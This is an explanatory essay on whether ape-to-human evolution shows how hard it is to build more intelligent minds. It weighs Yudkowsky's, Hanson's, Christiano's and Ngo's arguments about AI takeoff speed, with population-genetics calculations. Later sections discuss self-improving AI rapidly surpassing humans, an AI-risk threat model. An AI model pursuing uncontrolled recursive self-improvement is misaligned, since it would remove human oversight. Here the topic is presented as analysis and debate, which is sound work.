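# Human evolution as evidence about how hard it is to build more intelligent minds

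## What is compared, and what the comparison is meant to show

Humans and chimpanzees descend from a population of apes that lived in Africa, most likely between five and a half and nine million years ago. The two species still share most of their DNA and the broad layout of their brains, but only humans have writing, mathematics and spacecraft. Some writers on artificial intelligence treat this contrast as evidence about how hard it is to get from one mind to a more intelligent one, a question on which there is very little other data. If a modest change turned an ape into a human, then engineers who can build something like an ape's mind may be close to building one like a human's, and it isn't obvious why progress should get harder just past the human level.

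Yudkowsky (2013) set out the argument at length in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a technical report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley. His larger subject was whether an AI that redesigns itself would gain enough from each improvement to make the next one. The answer bears on how long a "takeoff" would last, meaning the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Nobody had a self-redesigning AI to measure in 2013, so he drew evidence from human evolution, which had already happened.

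### The species and the dates

Chimpanzees are relatives of humans, not ancestors, and their lineage has been evolving for exactly as long as ours since the two separated. It split again about 1.7 million years ago, into bonobos and common chimpanzees, according to *A high-quality bonobo genome refines the analysis of hominid evolution*.

Researchers have not agreed on any fossil as the last common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees, and there are few places to look for one. In *Parting ways*, d'Oliveira Coelho and colleagues (2026) point out that the only African vertebrate fossils from between 9 and 7.2 million years ago are about 200 from a single Ethiopian rock formation. Researchers therefore have to infer what the ancestor was like. If chimpanzees, bonobos and gorillas share a trait with the earliest hominins (species on the human side of the split), the ancestor probably had it too.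 By this reasoning, the ancestor's brain was probably very roughly the size of a chimpanzee's.

Behaviour leaves fewer traces, so researchers usually use living chimpanzees as a stand-in for the common ancestor. Chimpanzees are already capable animals. The neurobiologist Robert Sapolsky writes in *The 2% Difference* that, among other things, they make tools, pass tool use down the generations, play power politics, and can learn to perform logical operations with symbols. The comparison understates how much ability the human lineage gained if chimpanzees have grown cleverer since the split, and overstates it if they have lost abilities.

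Estimates of the date of the split disagree. Yoo, Rhie and colleagues (2025), in *Complete sequencing of ape genomes*, produced near-complete genomes for six ape species and dated the split to between 5.5 and 6.3 million years ago. d'Oliveira Coelho and colleagues pooled genome-based estimates that other teams had published from 2005 to 2023, so their analysis does not include the 2025 genomes. They dropped any estimate younger than 4.4 million years, because widely accepted hominin fossils are about that old. They dated the split to 8.0 million years ago, with a 99.5% probability that it came before 7 million years ago.

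Much of the difficulty comes from converting genetic differences into years, which requires a mutation rate. Researchers can measure the rate in living families by comparing children with their parents. But *Human Germline Mutation and the Erratic Evolutionary Clock* shows that such rates, taken at face value, put the split at 12 million years ago and push older primate splits back to implausible dates. Fossils can help narrow the range. If *Sahelanthropus*, a species from Chad about 7.2 million years old, was a hominin, then 6.3 million years is too recent, but its status is still disputed.

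At 25 years per generation, 6 million years is 240,000 generations and 8 million years is 320,000. The older date gives selection a third more time, which would not confirm or refute any of the positions in the debate about intelligence.

Yudkowsky puts the human brain at around four times the size of a chimpanzee's, a common figure in this debate. Sapolsky's description of the chimpanzee brain as "about one-third the size" of the human brain is closer, because typical volumes are about 1,350 cubic centimetres for humans and 400 for chimpanzees, a ratio of roughly 3.4.

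The often-quoted 98 or 99% genetic similarity between humans and chimpanzees also needs explaining, because such figures leave out DNA that has no clear counterpart in the other genome. A review, *Differences between human and chimpanzee genomes and their implications in gene expression*, traces the 99% to early work that compared only protein-coding sequences. The first near-complete comparison, in 2005, found that single-letter differences made up 1.23% of human DNA and that larger insertions and deletions added about 3%. Aligning more of the two genomes lowers the similarity slightly, to 98.07% in *MUMmer4*, a paper on alignment software.

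The table also includes Neanderthals, a late side branch. Hou's *Neanderthals and Modern Humans Diverged Earlier than Thought* reports that, according to a study of fossil teeth, they split from our line at least twice as long ago as earlier estimates suggested.

| What | Current figure |
|---|---|
| Human–chimpanzee split | 5.5–6.3 million years ago (Yoo and colleagues) or about 8.0 million (d'Oliveira Coelho and colleagues) |
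| Typical brain volume | Human about 1,350 cm³; chimpanzee about 400 cm³ |
| DNA similarity where the genomes align | About 98–99% |
| *Sahelanthropus* (disputed hominin) | About 7.2 million years ago |
| *Orrorin* and *Ardipithecus* | About 6.3 to 4.3 million years ago |
| *Australopithecus* | From about 4.2 million years ago |
| *Homo erectus* | From about 1.8 million years ago |
| Neanderthal line separates from ours | About 400,000 years ago, or at least 800,000 (Hou) |
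| *Homo sapiens* | From about 300,000 years ago |

### Natural selection as a search

Drawing a conclusion about difficulty from these facts requires treating evolution as a search, although no one directs it. Each birth in effect tests a slightly different genome. The genome's score is the number of surviving offspring, and genomes with higher scores leave more copies in the next generation. The amount of search is then the number of births, or more loosely the amount of selection a population has undergone.

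An organism's fitness is its expected number of surviving offspring relative to the population average. The selection coefficient, *s*, is the proportional advantage a gene variant gives its carriers. If *s* = 0.03, carriers leave 3% more surviving offspring than the average. A variant reaches fixation when every member of the population carries it.

Two standard approximations, which Yudkowsky uses, show how slow this is. A single new mutation with a small advantage *s* has a probability of about 2*s* of reaching fixation. In a population of *N* individuals, a mutation that does reach fixation takes about 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations to get there.

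The first formula gives low odds because a new variant starts in one individual, who may die young or have no children despite the advantage. The second follows from compound growth. The number of carriers grows by a factor of about 1 + *s* each generation, so the variant takes roughly ln(*N*)/*s* generations to spread from one copy to half the population, and about as long again to spread through the rest.

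Yudkowsky gives the example of a mutation with a 3% fitness advantage in a population of half a million. It has a 6% chance of spreading to the whole population, so it has to arise about 17 times, on average, before one copy succeeds. That copy then takes 875 generations, or about 22,000 years, to spread. With an advantage of 0.1%, the chance falls to 0.2%, so most such mutations never spread, and those that do take about 26,000 generations, or 650,000 years.

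Many variants can spread at once if each is beneficial on its own. But if variant B helps only those who already carry A, selection cannot favour B until A is common, and if C needs both, selection cannot favour C until both are common. Improvements that depend on earlier ones must therefore spread in sequence. In 300,000 generations there is room for about 340 successive steps of 875 generations each. This count is rough because it ignores the time each mutation takes to appear and the head start B gets when A is common but not yet universal. Still, it suggests why Yudkowsky finds it unsurprising that a few hundred thousand generations produced a modified ape brain and no wholly new organ, even if selection on brains was intense.

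### Information, search and effect

The claim that "a small change made a big difference" is ambiguous. The size of a change can mean its description length (the number of bits needed to specify it given what is already there), the search effort (the number of trials it took to find), or its effect (what it enables its bearer to do). People switch between these meanings without noticing, which causes much of the argument about humans and chimpanzees.

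A very short piece of information can be hard to find and have large consequences. A six-digit phone passcode, for example, holds about 20 bits, less than a short word in a text message. Guessing it takes half a million tries on average, assuming the phone doesn't lock the guesser out, and entering it opens the owner's messages, photographs and bank account.

Now suppose the phone buzzes whenever a digit is right. The code is no shorter and unlocks the same things, but sixty tries are enough, because the guesser can work out one digit at a time. If the phone turns out to be empty, the code is just as hard to guess, but guessing it achieves nothing.

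Natural selection is fast, by its own standards, when each genetic variant is useful on its own, because selection can keep one variant while the next arises. When several variants are useless until they occur together, selection can't favor them until the whole combination arises by chance. Counting the genetic differences between two species does not reveal which of these situations their ancestors were in.

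Neurons come from repeated cell division, and by Sapolsky's account the cells that build a human brain go through only a couple more rounds of doubling than those that build a chimpanzee's. Few genes control when the doubling stops. A threefold difference in brain size takes only about 1.6 doublings, so the genetic change needed to keep the cells dividing a little longer could be very small.

Sapolsky concludes that the number of neurons explains the human mind. Yudkowsky also thinks that evolution added little to produce humans, but he attributes most of the difference to better algorithms, meaning how the brain processes information. He argues that organ size can change quickly under strong selection, so if enlarging an *Australopithecus* brain had been enough to make a human, the change would probably have taken much less time. A short description of the change in brain size might therefore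 leave out most of what made the difference.

Effects are no easier to define. We can measure them by number of offspring, by individuals' performance on tests, or by what the species as a whole has built, and these measures can disagree widely. A slightly cleverer ape might leave many more children because mates prefer clever partners, without being comparably better at solving problems. And spacecraft are the work of very many people drawing on a long written record, rather than of any individual brain.

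### The two questions

Comparing ape and human minds is meant to show how much had to be added to an ape's mind to get a human one, and whether each further gain in intelligence was harder or easier to achieve than the one before it.

The second question is how the search effort needed for each further gain in cognitive ability changes with the level already reached. If this difficulty curve rises, each gain takes more effort than the last, and a mind that improves itself may run out of improvements it has the resources to find. If the curve is flat, progress continues at whatever rate the search can sustain. If it falls, progress gets easier. Some writers instead discuss the return on selection, which is the gain in cognitive ability per unit of selection applied and is high when difficulty is low.

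Yudkowsky's simplest illustration uses round figures of 3.2 million years from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* and 1.8 million from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens*. If the later gain had been as large as the earlier one but had required ten times as much selection, it would have taken 32 million years at a constant rate of selection, rather than 1.8 million. The illustration assumes that the two gains were comparable in size and that years are a fair measure of search. Yudkowsky grants that the fossil markers are open to challenge and that selection on brains probably intensified along the way. More search per year would mean that the later gains took more search than the elapsed time suggests.

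There is also no agreed unit of intelligence, so a claim that difficulty rose or fell means little without a stated scale. Someone who measures intelligence by brain volume and someone who measures it by what a species can make may draw opposite conclusions from the same fossils.

Knowing how large the human addition was doesn't tell us how hard it was to find, or vice versa. It might have been small but extremely hard to find, like the passcode, or large but built from thousands of easy steps, each of which was a net benefit.

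Yudkowsky's answer is that evolution added rather little to an already elaborate ape brain, and that there is no sign in the record of difficulty rising along the way. One reply is that evolution had not been selecting for general ability before the human lineage, so the fast gains came from a change in what selection favoured and are poor evidence about how hard intelligence is to improve. Another gives most of the credit to cumulative culture, the knowledge that each generation learns from the last and improves. On this view, individual human and chimpanzee minds differ much less than the two species' achievements do. A more sceptical argument is that we could only have found ourselves on a planet where intelligence evolved, so its evolution might look ordinary to us even if it was very unlikely. Even someone who accepts Yudkowsky's reading of the biology can doubt that the steps that were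 easy or hard for evolution will be the same for human engineers, who plan ahead and do not work by mutation.

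## The view that human intelligence was a small and not unusually hard addition

Yudkowsky first set out this view in late 2008, when he and the economist Robin Hanson debated the future of AI in a series of blog posts. The posts make up most of *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" was their word for an AI improving itself very quickly.

He started from the fact that natural selection worked in the same way throughout the evolution of mammals. If better brains had become steadily harder to find, he argued, progress should have slowed on the way to the human level. He saw no slowdown in the fossil dates, and the human brain is only about three times as large as expected for a primate of our size. He took this to mean that a blind search of roughly constant power had kept producing better brains. A mind that searched for improvements to itself would get better at searching with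 each success, so its progress should speed up.

The 2013 report keeps this outline and adds arguments about why brains grew and how much of an advantage each mutation must have given. Some of these arguments are much stronger than others.

### Algorithms and hardware

Yudkowsky's case for crediting algorithms depends on his claim that selection could have enlarged the brain much faster than it did. A rough calculation supports that claim. Brain volume in living people has a standard deviation of around 10% of the average. If that percentage stayed the same as brains grew, a human-sized brain would be about 12 standard deviations above a chimpanzee-sized one. An increase of a hundredth of a standard deviation per generation would be slow by the standards of animal breeding. At that rate, the whole change would take 1,200 generations, or 30,000 years, but our ancestors took at least 200 times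 as long.

So a shortage of genetic variants for bigger brains probably wasn't what kept brains small. Poor algorithms might have made extra brain tissue not worth having, as Yudkowsky thinks. But large brains also need a lot of energy and make childbirth dangerous, and either problem could have prevented larger brains from evolving until conditions changed. Nobody can observe the algorithms of an *Australopithecus*, so the case for Yudkowsky's explanation depends on how well the other explanations fit the evidence.

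Yudkowsky cites a correlation of about 0.3 between brain size and measured IQ among living people, some of which could reflect things like childhood nutrition. Even if none of it does, brain size accounts for only 9% of the variation in scores. He also points out that the mathematician John von Neumann did not seem to need a brain even twice the average size. Factors other than brain size clearly matter a great deal within our species. It is harder to say whether they matter as much between species, because people's brains differ in size by tens of per cent, while a human brain is more than three times the size of a chimpanzee's.

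Yudkowsky argues that human evolution needed nothing like a hundredfold increase in brain size, even to make room for whatever new algorithms it produced. This is his reply to the claim that an AI could never get far beyond us because each further gain in intelligence would take exponentially more computing power.

This rules out steep requirements but not milder ones. Suppose every gain as large as the one from chimpanzee to human required a brain 3.4 times larger. The requirement would still be exponential, and ten such gains would need about 200,000 times the hardware. But it would do little to stop an AI from making the first few, since computing power is far easier to expand than a skull. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make this comparison in a note to *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book. They observe that OpenAI's language models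 grew about a thousandfold in four years, going by an unofficial estimate for GPT-4. If parameters were comparable to brain volume, which is doubtful, that would be between five and six increases of 3.4 times.

Yudkowsky himself raised a different doubt in 2008, that a human brain might have hardly more "cognitive horsepower" than a chimpanzee's. Evolution may have only rearranged a few parts so that less of it was wasted. In that case, he wrote, another sixfold increase in processing power might not produce anything far beyond a human.

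### Why a better brain might become a bigger one

Yudkowsky treats the growth of the brain as evidence about fitness, not as a measurement of how intelligence scales with size. He infers that extra brain tissue must have become more worthwhile to its owners, presumably because their brains were using it better.

A human brain takes roughly 20% of the body's energy. A mutation that cut this to 19% without impairing thought would free energy for the immune system, muscle or anything else that helps the animal leave offspring. If hominins could already outwit a deer, and thinking better brought no more meat, selection should favor smaller brains. Yet hominin brains grew, so Yudkowsky concludes that further thinking still brought substantial benefits and that larger brains still produced substantially more of it.

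Economists call this pattern the Jevons paradox. When lighting becomes more efficient, people may spend more on it, because each unit of electricity produces more light. But people whose rooms are already as bright as they like will spend less.

A simple model shows when each outcome occurs. Let *B* be brain size, *e* its efficiency (the useful thinking done by each unit of brain) and *c* the cost in fitness of feeding each unit. The amount of thinking is then *eB*. Suppose it brings a fitness benefit of

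(eB)^a / a

and the brain costs *cB*. The number *a* sets how quickly the benefits tail off. At *a* = 1 every extra unit of thinking is worth as much as the last, and lower values mean faster diminishing returns.

Selection favours a larger brain as long as one more unit brings more benefit than it costs. The benefit of one more unit is e^a × B^(a − 1). Setting this equal to *c* and solving for *B* gives the best size:

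B = (e^a / c)^(1/(1 − a))

With *a* = 0.5, this simplifies to B = e/c². A brain 3.5 times larger could result from a 3.5-fold rise in efficiency, or from a fall in cost to about 53% of its old value, because 1/0.53² is about 3.5. Other values of *a* give very different requirements.

| Value of *a* | Efficiency needed for a brain 3.5 times larger, at the old cost | Cost needed for a brain 3.5 times larger, at the old efficiency |
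|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.37 times the old | 78% of the old |
| 0.5 | 3.5 times | 53% |
| 0.2 | 150 times | 37% |
| Close to 0 (benefit grows as a logarithm) | No increase is enough | 29% |
| −1 (benefit approaches a ceiling) | None: greater efficiency shrinks the brain | 8% |

The middle column is a more precise version of Yudkowsky's conclusion. If better algorithms alone enlarged the brain, then *a* was above zero, meaning that the fitness benefit of thinking grew faster than logarithmically. If the benefit had grown only logarithmically, the animal would have kept the same size brain and done more thinking with it.

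Yudkowsky acknowledges two limits to his argument. First, brain size alone can't separate how much extra thinking a larger brain provides from how many extra offspring better thinking produces. Second, recent human evolution gives the argument less support. Neanderthals may have had larger brains than modern humans, and some people have large heads without their mothers having died in childbirth. Yudkowsky infers that selection for bigger brains has not been strong lately, and he thinks it plausible that returns on cognition or on brain size have levelled off enough for better algorithms to shrink the brain.

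### Cheaper energy as a rival explanation

A more serious difficulty is that when *c* falls, the best brain size rises for every value of *a* (right-hand column of the table), including values at which more efficient thinking would have shrunk the brain. So richer food, cooking or a faster metabolism could have enlarged hominin brains even if the benefits of extra thinking were diminishing sharply.

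Here *c* is the fitness lost to each gram of brain, and calories are only part of it. A gram of brain may burn the same number of calories as before and still reduce fitness less, if its owner can replace them with less time, effort or danger. So we can't use the brain's large share of the energy budget to choose between the two explanations. A brain 3.5 times larger burns about 3.5 times as many calories whether it grew because thinking improved or because food got easier to find.

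There is good evidence that human energy budgets did change. Adjusted for body size, people use roughly 400 kilocalories a day more than chimpanzees. If a person uses 1,500 kilocalories a day at rest and the brain takes a fifth of that, the brain uses about 300, while a chimpanzee-sized one would use about 90. The extra 400 more than covers the difference of about 210. Humans also save energy by having smaller guts than expected for an ape of our size, and by eating cooked or pounded food, which takes less work to digest. Foragers have babies closer together than chimpanzees do, and people carry more fat. We would expect both if more calories had become available for every purpose, and better algorithms alone would not explain either.

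The evidence fits some versions of this explanation better than others. Hominins were using stone tools to butcher animals before the main growth in brain size, so meat came early enough to help supply the energy for it. Cooking may have come too late. The firmest early traces of controlled fire are about a million years old, and regular use shows up much later, but *Homo erectus* already had a brain around twice the size of a chimpanzee's a million years ago. Earlier fires may have left no trace. Mammals with large brains don't generally have small guts, which counts against the idea that smaller guts freed up energy for bigger brains.

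Easily obtained food is not enough by itself to produce larger brains. Domestic pigs and dogs get their food from people and have smaller brains than wild boar and wolves. Breeding for tameness may account for some of that difference, but the example still shows that a secure food supply need not lead to more investment in thinking. Extra energy goes into brains only if thinking brings more offspring than other uses of that energy. The model supports this. If the benefits of thinking were approaching a ceiling, as in the bottom row, the burden of maintaining brain tissue would have had to fall to 8% of its earlier level. Nobody has measured that burden in extinct hominins, but a twelvefold fall is much harder to believe than a halving.

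Better brains may also have helped our ancestors get the energy that made those brains possible, since hunting, toolmaking and using fire all depend on intelligence. Easier access to energy would then be one of the benefits of intelligence, which is closer to Yudkowsky's position than to his critics'. How much of those skills came from individual brains, and how much from people learning from each other, is a separate dispute.

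A third possibility is that thinking became more valuable without becoming more efficient. In the model, multiplying the whole benefit by 1.87 has the same effect as cutting the cost to 53%. This could happen through sexual selection, in which mates prefer clever partners. In *Surprised by Brains*, Yudkowsky's dialogue from the 2008 debate, one speaker says that steadily growing brains don't look like diminishing returns, and the sceptic answers that the growth is probably just sexual selection.

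The increase in brain size during human evolution is evidence against the idea that greater intelligence had stopped being useful. But to conclude that the benefits stayed large, we would also need independent evidence of how hard food was to get and how much intelligence helped our ancestors survive and reproduce.

### How much each mutation had to be worth

Yudkowsky takes seriously the possibility that stronger selection on brains hid a rise in the difficulty of improving them, since hominins were increasingly competing with their brains. He considers a hypothetical thousandfold increase in selection. His reply uses the two approximations introduced earlier, that a beneficial mutation has about a 2*s* chance of fixation and takes about 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations to reach it.

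A mutation with half the advantage of another takes twice as long to spread and is half as likely to spread at all. Yudkowsky writes that an adaptation with a thousandth of the advantage would not evolve. He concludes that the returns on single mutations cannot have fallen far, because human brains kept evolving. In his view, strong selection throughout the period would mean that humans are vastly more intelligent than chimpanzees, not that intelligence had become harder to improve.

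Yudkowsky's figure of 875 generations for a 3% advantage is right, and population size makes little difference to it. In a 2007 essay on the site Read the Sequences, he gives 768 generations for a population of 100,000, only 12% fewer than for a population five times as large.

The 2*s* rule comes from asking whether a mutation's descendants ever die out. Suppose each carrier leaves 1 + *s* carriers on average, with the actual number varying at random around that (a Poisson distribution). If *p* is the chance that a line of descent survives for good, then the line dies out only if every branch does, which gives

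1 − p = e^(−(1 + s)p)

When *s* is small, the solution is close to p = 2s. A beneficial mutation spreading on its own is unlikely to be lost once it has survived the early generations. A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare makes the same point, then covers several mutations competing at once, which requires different mathematics. Sexual reproduction reduces that competition by combining mutations from different individuals, though mutations close together on a chromosome can still interfere with each other.

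Both rules fail for very weak mutations. A reader's comment on *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*, a forum repost of the 2007 essay, gives a fuller formula for the chance of fixation:

(1 − e^(−2s)) / (1 − e^(−4Ns))

For Yudkowsky's example it gives 5.8%, close to the 6% from the simple rule. As *s* approaches zero it gives 1/(2*N*), because a mutation with no effect can still spread by luck. Such a mutation takes about 4*N* generations to spread, on average, according to *Evolution 14 how a single mutation spreads everywhere* (2007). That is 40,000 generations in a population of 10,000, a common estimate of the long-term effective size of the ancestral human population. For an advantage of 0.01%, the simple rule for time would give about 184,000 generations, more than four times as long as with no advantage.

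These corrections don't affect Yudkowsky's example, but his conclusion has a deeper problem. His question is about a mutation's effect on intelligence, while *s* measures its effect on offspring. That effect is the product of how much the mutation raises intelligence and how many extra offspring each unit of intelligence brings, so a minimum for *s* doesn't set a minimum for the gain in intelligence.

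If a typical mutation raises cleverness by *g*, and each unit of cleverness adds *v* to fitness, the mutation's advantage is *s* = *gv*. The average number of such mutations that succeed is proportional to *gv*, and each success adds *g*, so the pace of progress is proportional to *g*²*v* if mutations arise at the same rate. If *v* rises a thousandfold, *g* can fall to about a thirty-second of its old value without slowing progress, because 32² is about 1,000. Each mutation's advantage would still be about 32 times larger than before, so it would spread easily. Similarly, a tenfold rise in *v* could hide a threefold decline in *g*.

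Yudkowsky acknowledges this possibility, saying that diminishing cognitive returns would require small gains in cleverness to bring outsized gains in fitness. He accepts that sexual selection could do this to some degree, and calls the overall story baroque. But selection on a trait ordinarily becomes stronger either because gains in the trait bring larger gains in fitness or because individuals differ more in the trait. Since he thinks that selection on brains almost certainly did intensify, he can't dismiss the first explanation as a curiosity. How much of a decline in returns it could hide depends on how much *v* rose, which nobody knows.

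The argument also assumes that each evolutionary change requires a new mutation, which then spreads to the whole population. Many traits instead evolve through thousands of variants that already exist in the population, each with a tiny effect. Selection shifts the trait's average by making many of these variants slightly more or less common. Breeders predict the change in the average per generation by multiplying the trait's heritability by the amount by which the parents exceed the average of their own generation.

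Brain size shows how little selection this can require. An increase of twelve standard deviations over 300,000 generations averages 0.00004 of a standard deviation per generation. If heritability was 0.5 and mutation kept replacing lost variation, parents' brains needed to be, on average, only 0.00008 of a standard deviation larger than the population's, or about a hundredth of a cubic centimetre in people today.

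Under selection that weak, a single variant that adds one cubic centimetre of brain would have an advantage of less than one in a million. In a population of 10,000, the fuller formula gives it about a one in 20,000 chance of spreading, almost exactly the same as a mutation with no effect. The 2*s* rule would give only about one in 800,000. Each variant's fate is mostly luck, but the small bias across thousands of variants is enough to produce the whole increase in average brain size.

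Selection surely wasn't so weak and uniform for millions of years, but the calculation shows that a species can keep evolving when each variant gives far less than a 3% advantage. The improvement in brains therefore puts no firm lower limit on how much each variant contributed. Smaller effects would still slow progress unless selection grew stronger to compensate, so the calculation doesn't show that returns did fall. Yudkowsky's picture may also fit new algorithms better than brain size, particularly where one change is useless until another is in place.

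### Folding the curve in on itself

The last step in the argument goes from evolution to minds that improve themselves. Hanson and Yudkowsky debated this step at length, and it depends on the difference between a process driven from outside and one that drives itself.

Yudkowsky uses the example of a bond that pays $10 a year. If the owner spends the interest, the total received grows linearly, from $10 to $20 to $30. If the owner buys more bonds with it, the total grows exponentially. Mathematically, he replaces y = f(t), where progress depends on time, with dy/dt = f(y), where the rate of progress depends on how much there has already been. He calls this folding the curve in on itself. Natural selection did not become better at improving brains by producing a good one, but an AI that improved its own ability to do AI research would become better at making further improvements.

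He expects one of two outcomes. A weak system makes a few improvements and stops. An optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster, can optimise itself and become perhaps 50% faster, but only once. EURISKO, an early AI program that could modify its own rules of thumb, improved some of them and then stopped making progress. A stronger system finds improvements that lead to more improvements, and its abilities grow rapidly. He says steady progress at a pace people could follow would need exactly the right law of diminishing returns.

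That last claim depends on the model. Suppose a mind's research power is proportional to its intelligence, and its rate of improvement is that power divided by the difficulty of the next gain. If difficulty stays flat, intelligence grows exponentially. If difficulty rises in proportion to intelligence, intelligence grows linearly, and if difficulty rises as the square root of intelligence, it grows as the square of time. The equation reaches infinity in a finite time only if difficulty falls as intelligence rises. None of these curves stops, and a wide range of them don't explode either. Yudkowsky's sharp division makes more sense if improvements come as separate discoveries. The chain of discoveries then dies out if each one leads to fewer than one more on average, and can keep growing if each leads to more than one.

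Commenting on this part of the debate, Goetz argued that difficulty rises much more steeply. He wrote that continued research in a single field brings only logarithmic returns, so constant progress requires exponentially growing resources. He mentioned, from memory, the rising investment needed to keep improving computer chips. If self-improvement follows the same pattern, an AI's progress would speed up very little.

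Yudkowsky thinks the returns depend on how the search is done. In the 2008 debate he discussed Michael Vassar's observation that chess players seem to gain rank in proportion to the time they study, whereas a search program usually needs exponentially more computing time for the same gain. Yudkowsky's explanation was that the chess computer Deep Blue searched through possible moves one after another, while Garry Kasparov had learned regularities that let him skip most of them. Vassar's remark was informal and concerns people learning what others mostly knew already, so it is weak evidence about research at the frontier.

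Hanson doubted that the feedback in an AI redesigning itself was so new. He replied that one kind of growth had opened up further kinds before, and that the question was how closely such an AI resembled those earlier cases. Yudkowsky answered that no one could predict the effects of the feedback from a description too coarse to include it. He also admitted that his equations could not describe how a real self-improving AI would develop, and he kept to qualitative predictions.

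Human evolution is evidence about only part of this disagreement. At best, it shows how the difficulty of increasing intelligence changed between an ape's mind and a human's. It provides no evidence about whether a mind twice as intelligent does twice as much useful research, because natural selection's power never depended on the intelligence of the minds it produced. It also provides no evidence about difficulty past the human level. Yudkowsky expects no sudden rise in difficulty there because there is no known reason for one to occur at exactly that point. He adds that psychology experiments find human thinking to be far from optimal. Expecting no sudden rise is a fair starting assumption, but a gradual rise could begin anywhere.

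### The 2025 restatement

Yudkowsky and Soares returned to the comparison in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *If Anyone Builds It* describes the human brain as "a larger and slightly upgraded version of the same hardware" and identifies size as the main anatomical difference, with some changes in wiring. Another page, *Can we adopt a wait-and-see approach?*, adds that there is no extra module for being very smart, and that a smooth path leads from brains like a chimpanzee's to brains like ours. The 2013 claim that algorithms account for most of the difference is largely absent.

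The authors argue instead that human intelligence came from crossing a threshold. Adding a little uranium to a pile can turn a reaction that dies out into one that keeps growing, even though the individual atoms are the same. In the same way, brains improved a little at a time until humans could do things that no other animal could. The authors don't claim to know what made the difference, but suggest it may have been communication, abstract thought, or several abilities that each had to become good enough.

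This is easier to defend than the 2013 argument because it requires no estimate of how hard each step was, but it also supports less. A threshold explains why a modest change could have an enormous effect, but we can't infer from crossing one what the next modest change would do. In 2008 Yudkowsky thought that human history only "lightly" suggested such a threshold, since a few million years is long enough for many complex changes to accumulate. The 2025 supplement says that AI will "probably" cross critical thresholds too, but that the book's main warning does not depend on this, because AI systems that kept improving slowly would eventually surpass us as well.

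## The view that evolution was not selecting for general ability

Yudkowsky treats human evolution as a search for better minds that kept finding them at a good pace, but there may have been no such search for most of that time. Natural selection favors animals that leave more offspring, and a talent for invention may help a chimpanzee do that less than good teeth or the right allies would. Paul Christiano used this point in *Takeoff speeds* (2018) to argue against expecting a sudden jump in AI.

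Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, accepts that chimpanzees have brains about a third the size of ours and almost none of our technology. If evolution had selected apes for technological ability for millions of years with almost no result, and a tripling of the brain and a little fine-tuning had then produced engineers, that would suggest that a small addition can turn a useless mind into a very powerful one, even under sustained selection for usefulness.

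Christiano answers that selection on chimpanzees was mostly for traits other than general ability. There may well be simple changes that would make a chimpanzee far better at technology but that did not spread because they brought few extra offspring. Once hominins began to benefit from such changes, many could spread quickly. AI developers want useful systems at every stage, so they should not leave a comparable number of simple improvements unmade. Christiano therefore expects AI to become useful gradually, starting with systems much cruder than a chimpanzee's brain.

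He and Yudkowsky largely agree on how little evolution added to the ape brain, but they disagree about whether the enormous effect of that addition is evidence of what the next small addition would do.

Christiano's gradual path is still very fast. He calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. At 3% annual growth, a doubling takes about 23 years. He also isn't certain that takeoff will be gradual. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a summary of the later debate, puts his probability of a fast takeoff at about a third.

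### A change of target, in numbers

Suppose selection produces 100 units of improvement in a group of animals every million years, divided between skill at invention and everything else, such as digestion and resistance to disease. For ten million years, 2% of the improvement goes to invention. Then the animals' way of life changes, and for the next two million years the share is 40%.

| | First 10 million years | Next 2 million years |
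|---|---|---|
| Gain in invention per million years | 2 | 40 |
| Gain in everything else per million years | 98 | 60 |
| Total gain per million years | 100 | 100 |
| Level of invention at the end | 20 | 100 |

Each unit of invention takes the same amount of selection throughout, but anyone who looked only at invention would see it take off. Its growth becomes twenty times faster, and four-fifths of the total gain comes in the last sixth of the time. A developer who put 40% of the effort into invention from the start would see steady growth instead, reaching level 20 after 0.5 million years, 50 after 1.25 million and 100 after 2.5 million.

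A change in what evolution selected for, like stronger selection, could hide a rise in difficulty. If each unit of invention had required ten times as much selection in the second period, invention would still have grown twice as fast as before.

However, the example assumes that the two kinds of improvement are separate. Suppose instead that foraging and invention both use memory and attention, so that every ten units gained elsewhere also add one unit of invention. Invention then grows by 11.8 units per million years in the first period and by 46 in the second, which is only about four times as fast. A change in what evolution selected for therefore explains less if different abilities depend more on the same parts of the brain.

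### Would a simple change have made apes better at culture?

Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, split the argument into two claims in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020). The first is that human progress would have been much less abrupt if evolution had been selecting for cultural ability all along. The second is that people, unlike evolution, will continually pursue whatever makes their AI systems more capable. He gave the first claim a probability of 50% and the second 30%, and called these numbers very rough. He framed the first claim around culture rather than science because it is easier to picture an ape with a little culture than one with a little science.

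He considered three reasons why other animals have so little of it:

- A little culture may not be worth much until an animal is already good at other things, such as remembering and getting on with others. He gave this a 40% chance of being the main reason.
- Culture may have been worth having, but hard for selection to favour. This got 45%.
- The skills may simply be too complex to evolve quickly. This got 15%.

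Only the second explanation fits Christiano's argument well. Language is no use to the first animal that has it, because no other animal understands it. Listeners also risk being deceived, and a speaker who shares something useful may get nothing back. Ngo doubted that these obstacles were decisive, since many animals have evolved altruistic behaviour, perhaps starting among relatives. He still gave this explanation the most weight, because he could imagine a few thousand years of strong artificial selection giving chimpanzees useful cultural skills.

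To support the first explanation, Ngo cited work by Lewis and Laland on how accurately animals copy each other. If each learner copies a skill correctly 90% of the time, the skill passes along a chain of about ten animals before one gets it wrong. At 95%, the chain is about twenty. A small gain in accuracy could therefore make culture much more valuable, whatever selection had been favouring before. One reader objected that some skills are much easier to copy than others, so the number of skills a group can keep might grow gradually even if each skill has a sharp threshold. Ngo agreed that his argument was not conclusive.

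Rohin Shah, an AI researcher, pointed out in the comments that simple changes to apes must have existed, since humans evolved. If anything, he thought, their existence supported a fast takeoff. Ngo replied that he meant changes that moderate selection for culture could produce in, say, 100,000 years. That is about a sixtieth to an eightieth of the time since the human and chimpanzee lineages split. It is long enough for only four or five of Yudkowsky's 3% mutations to spread one after another, though selection on existing variants could produce more change.

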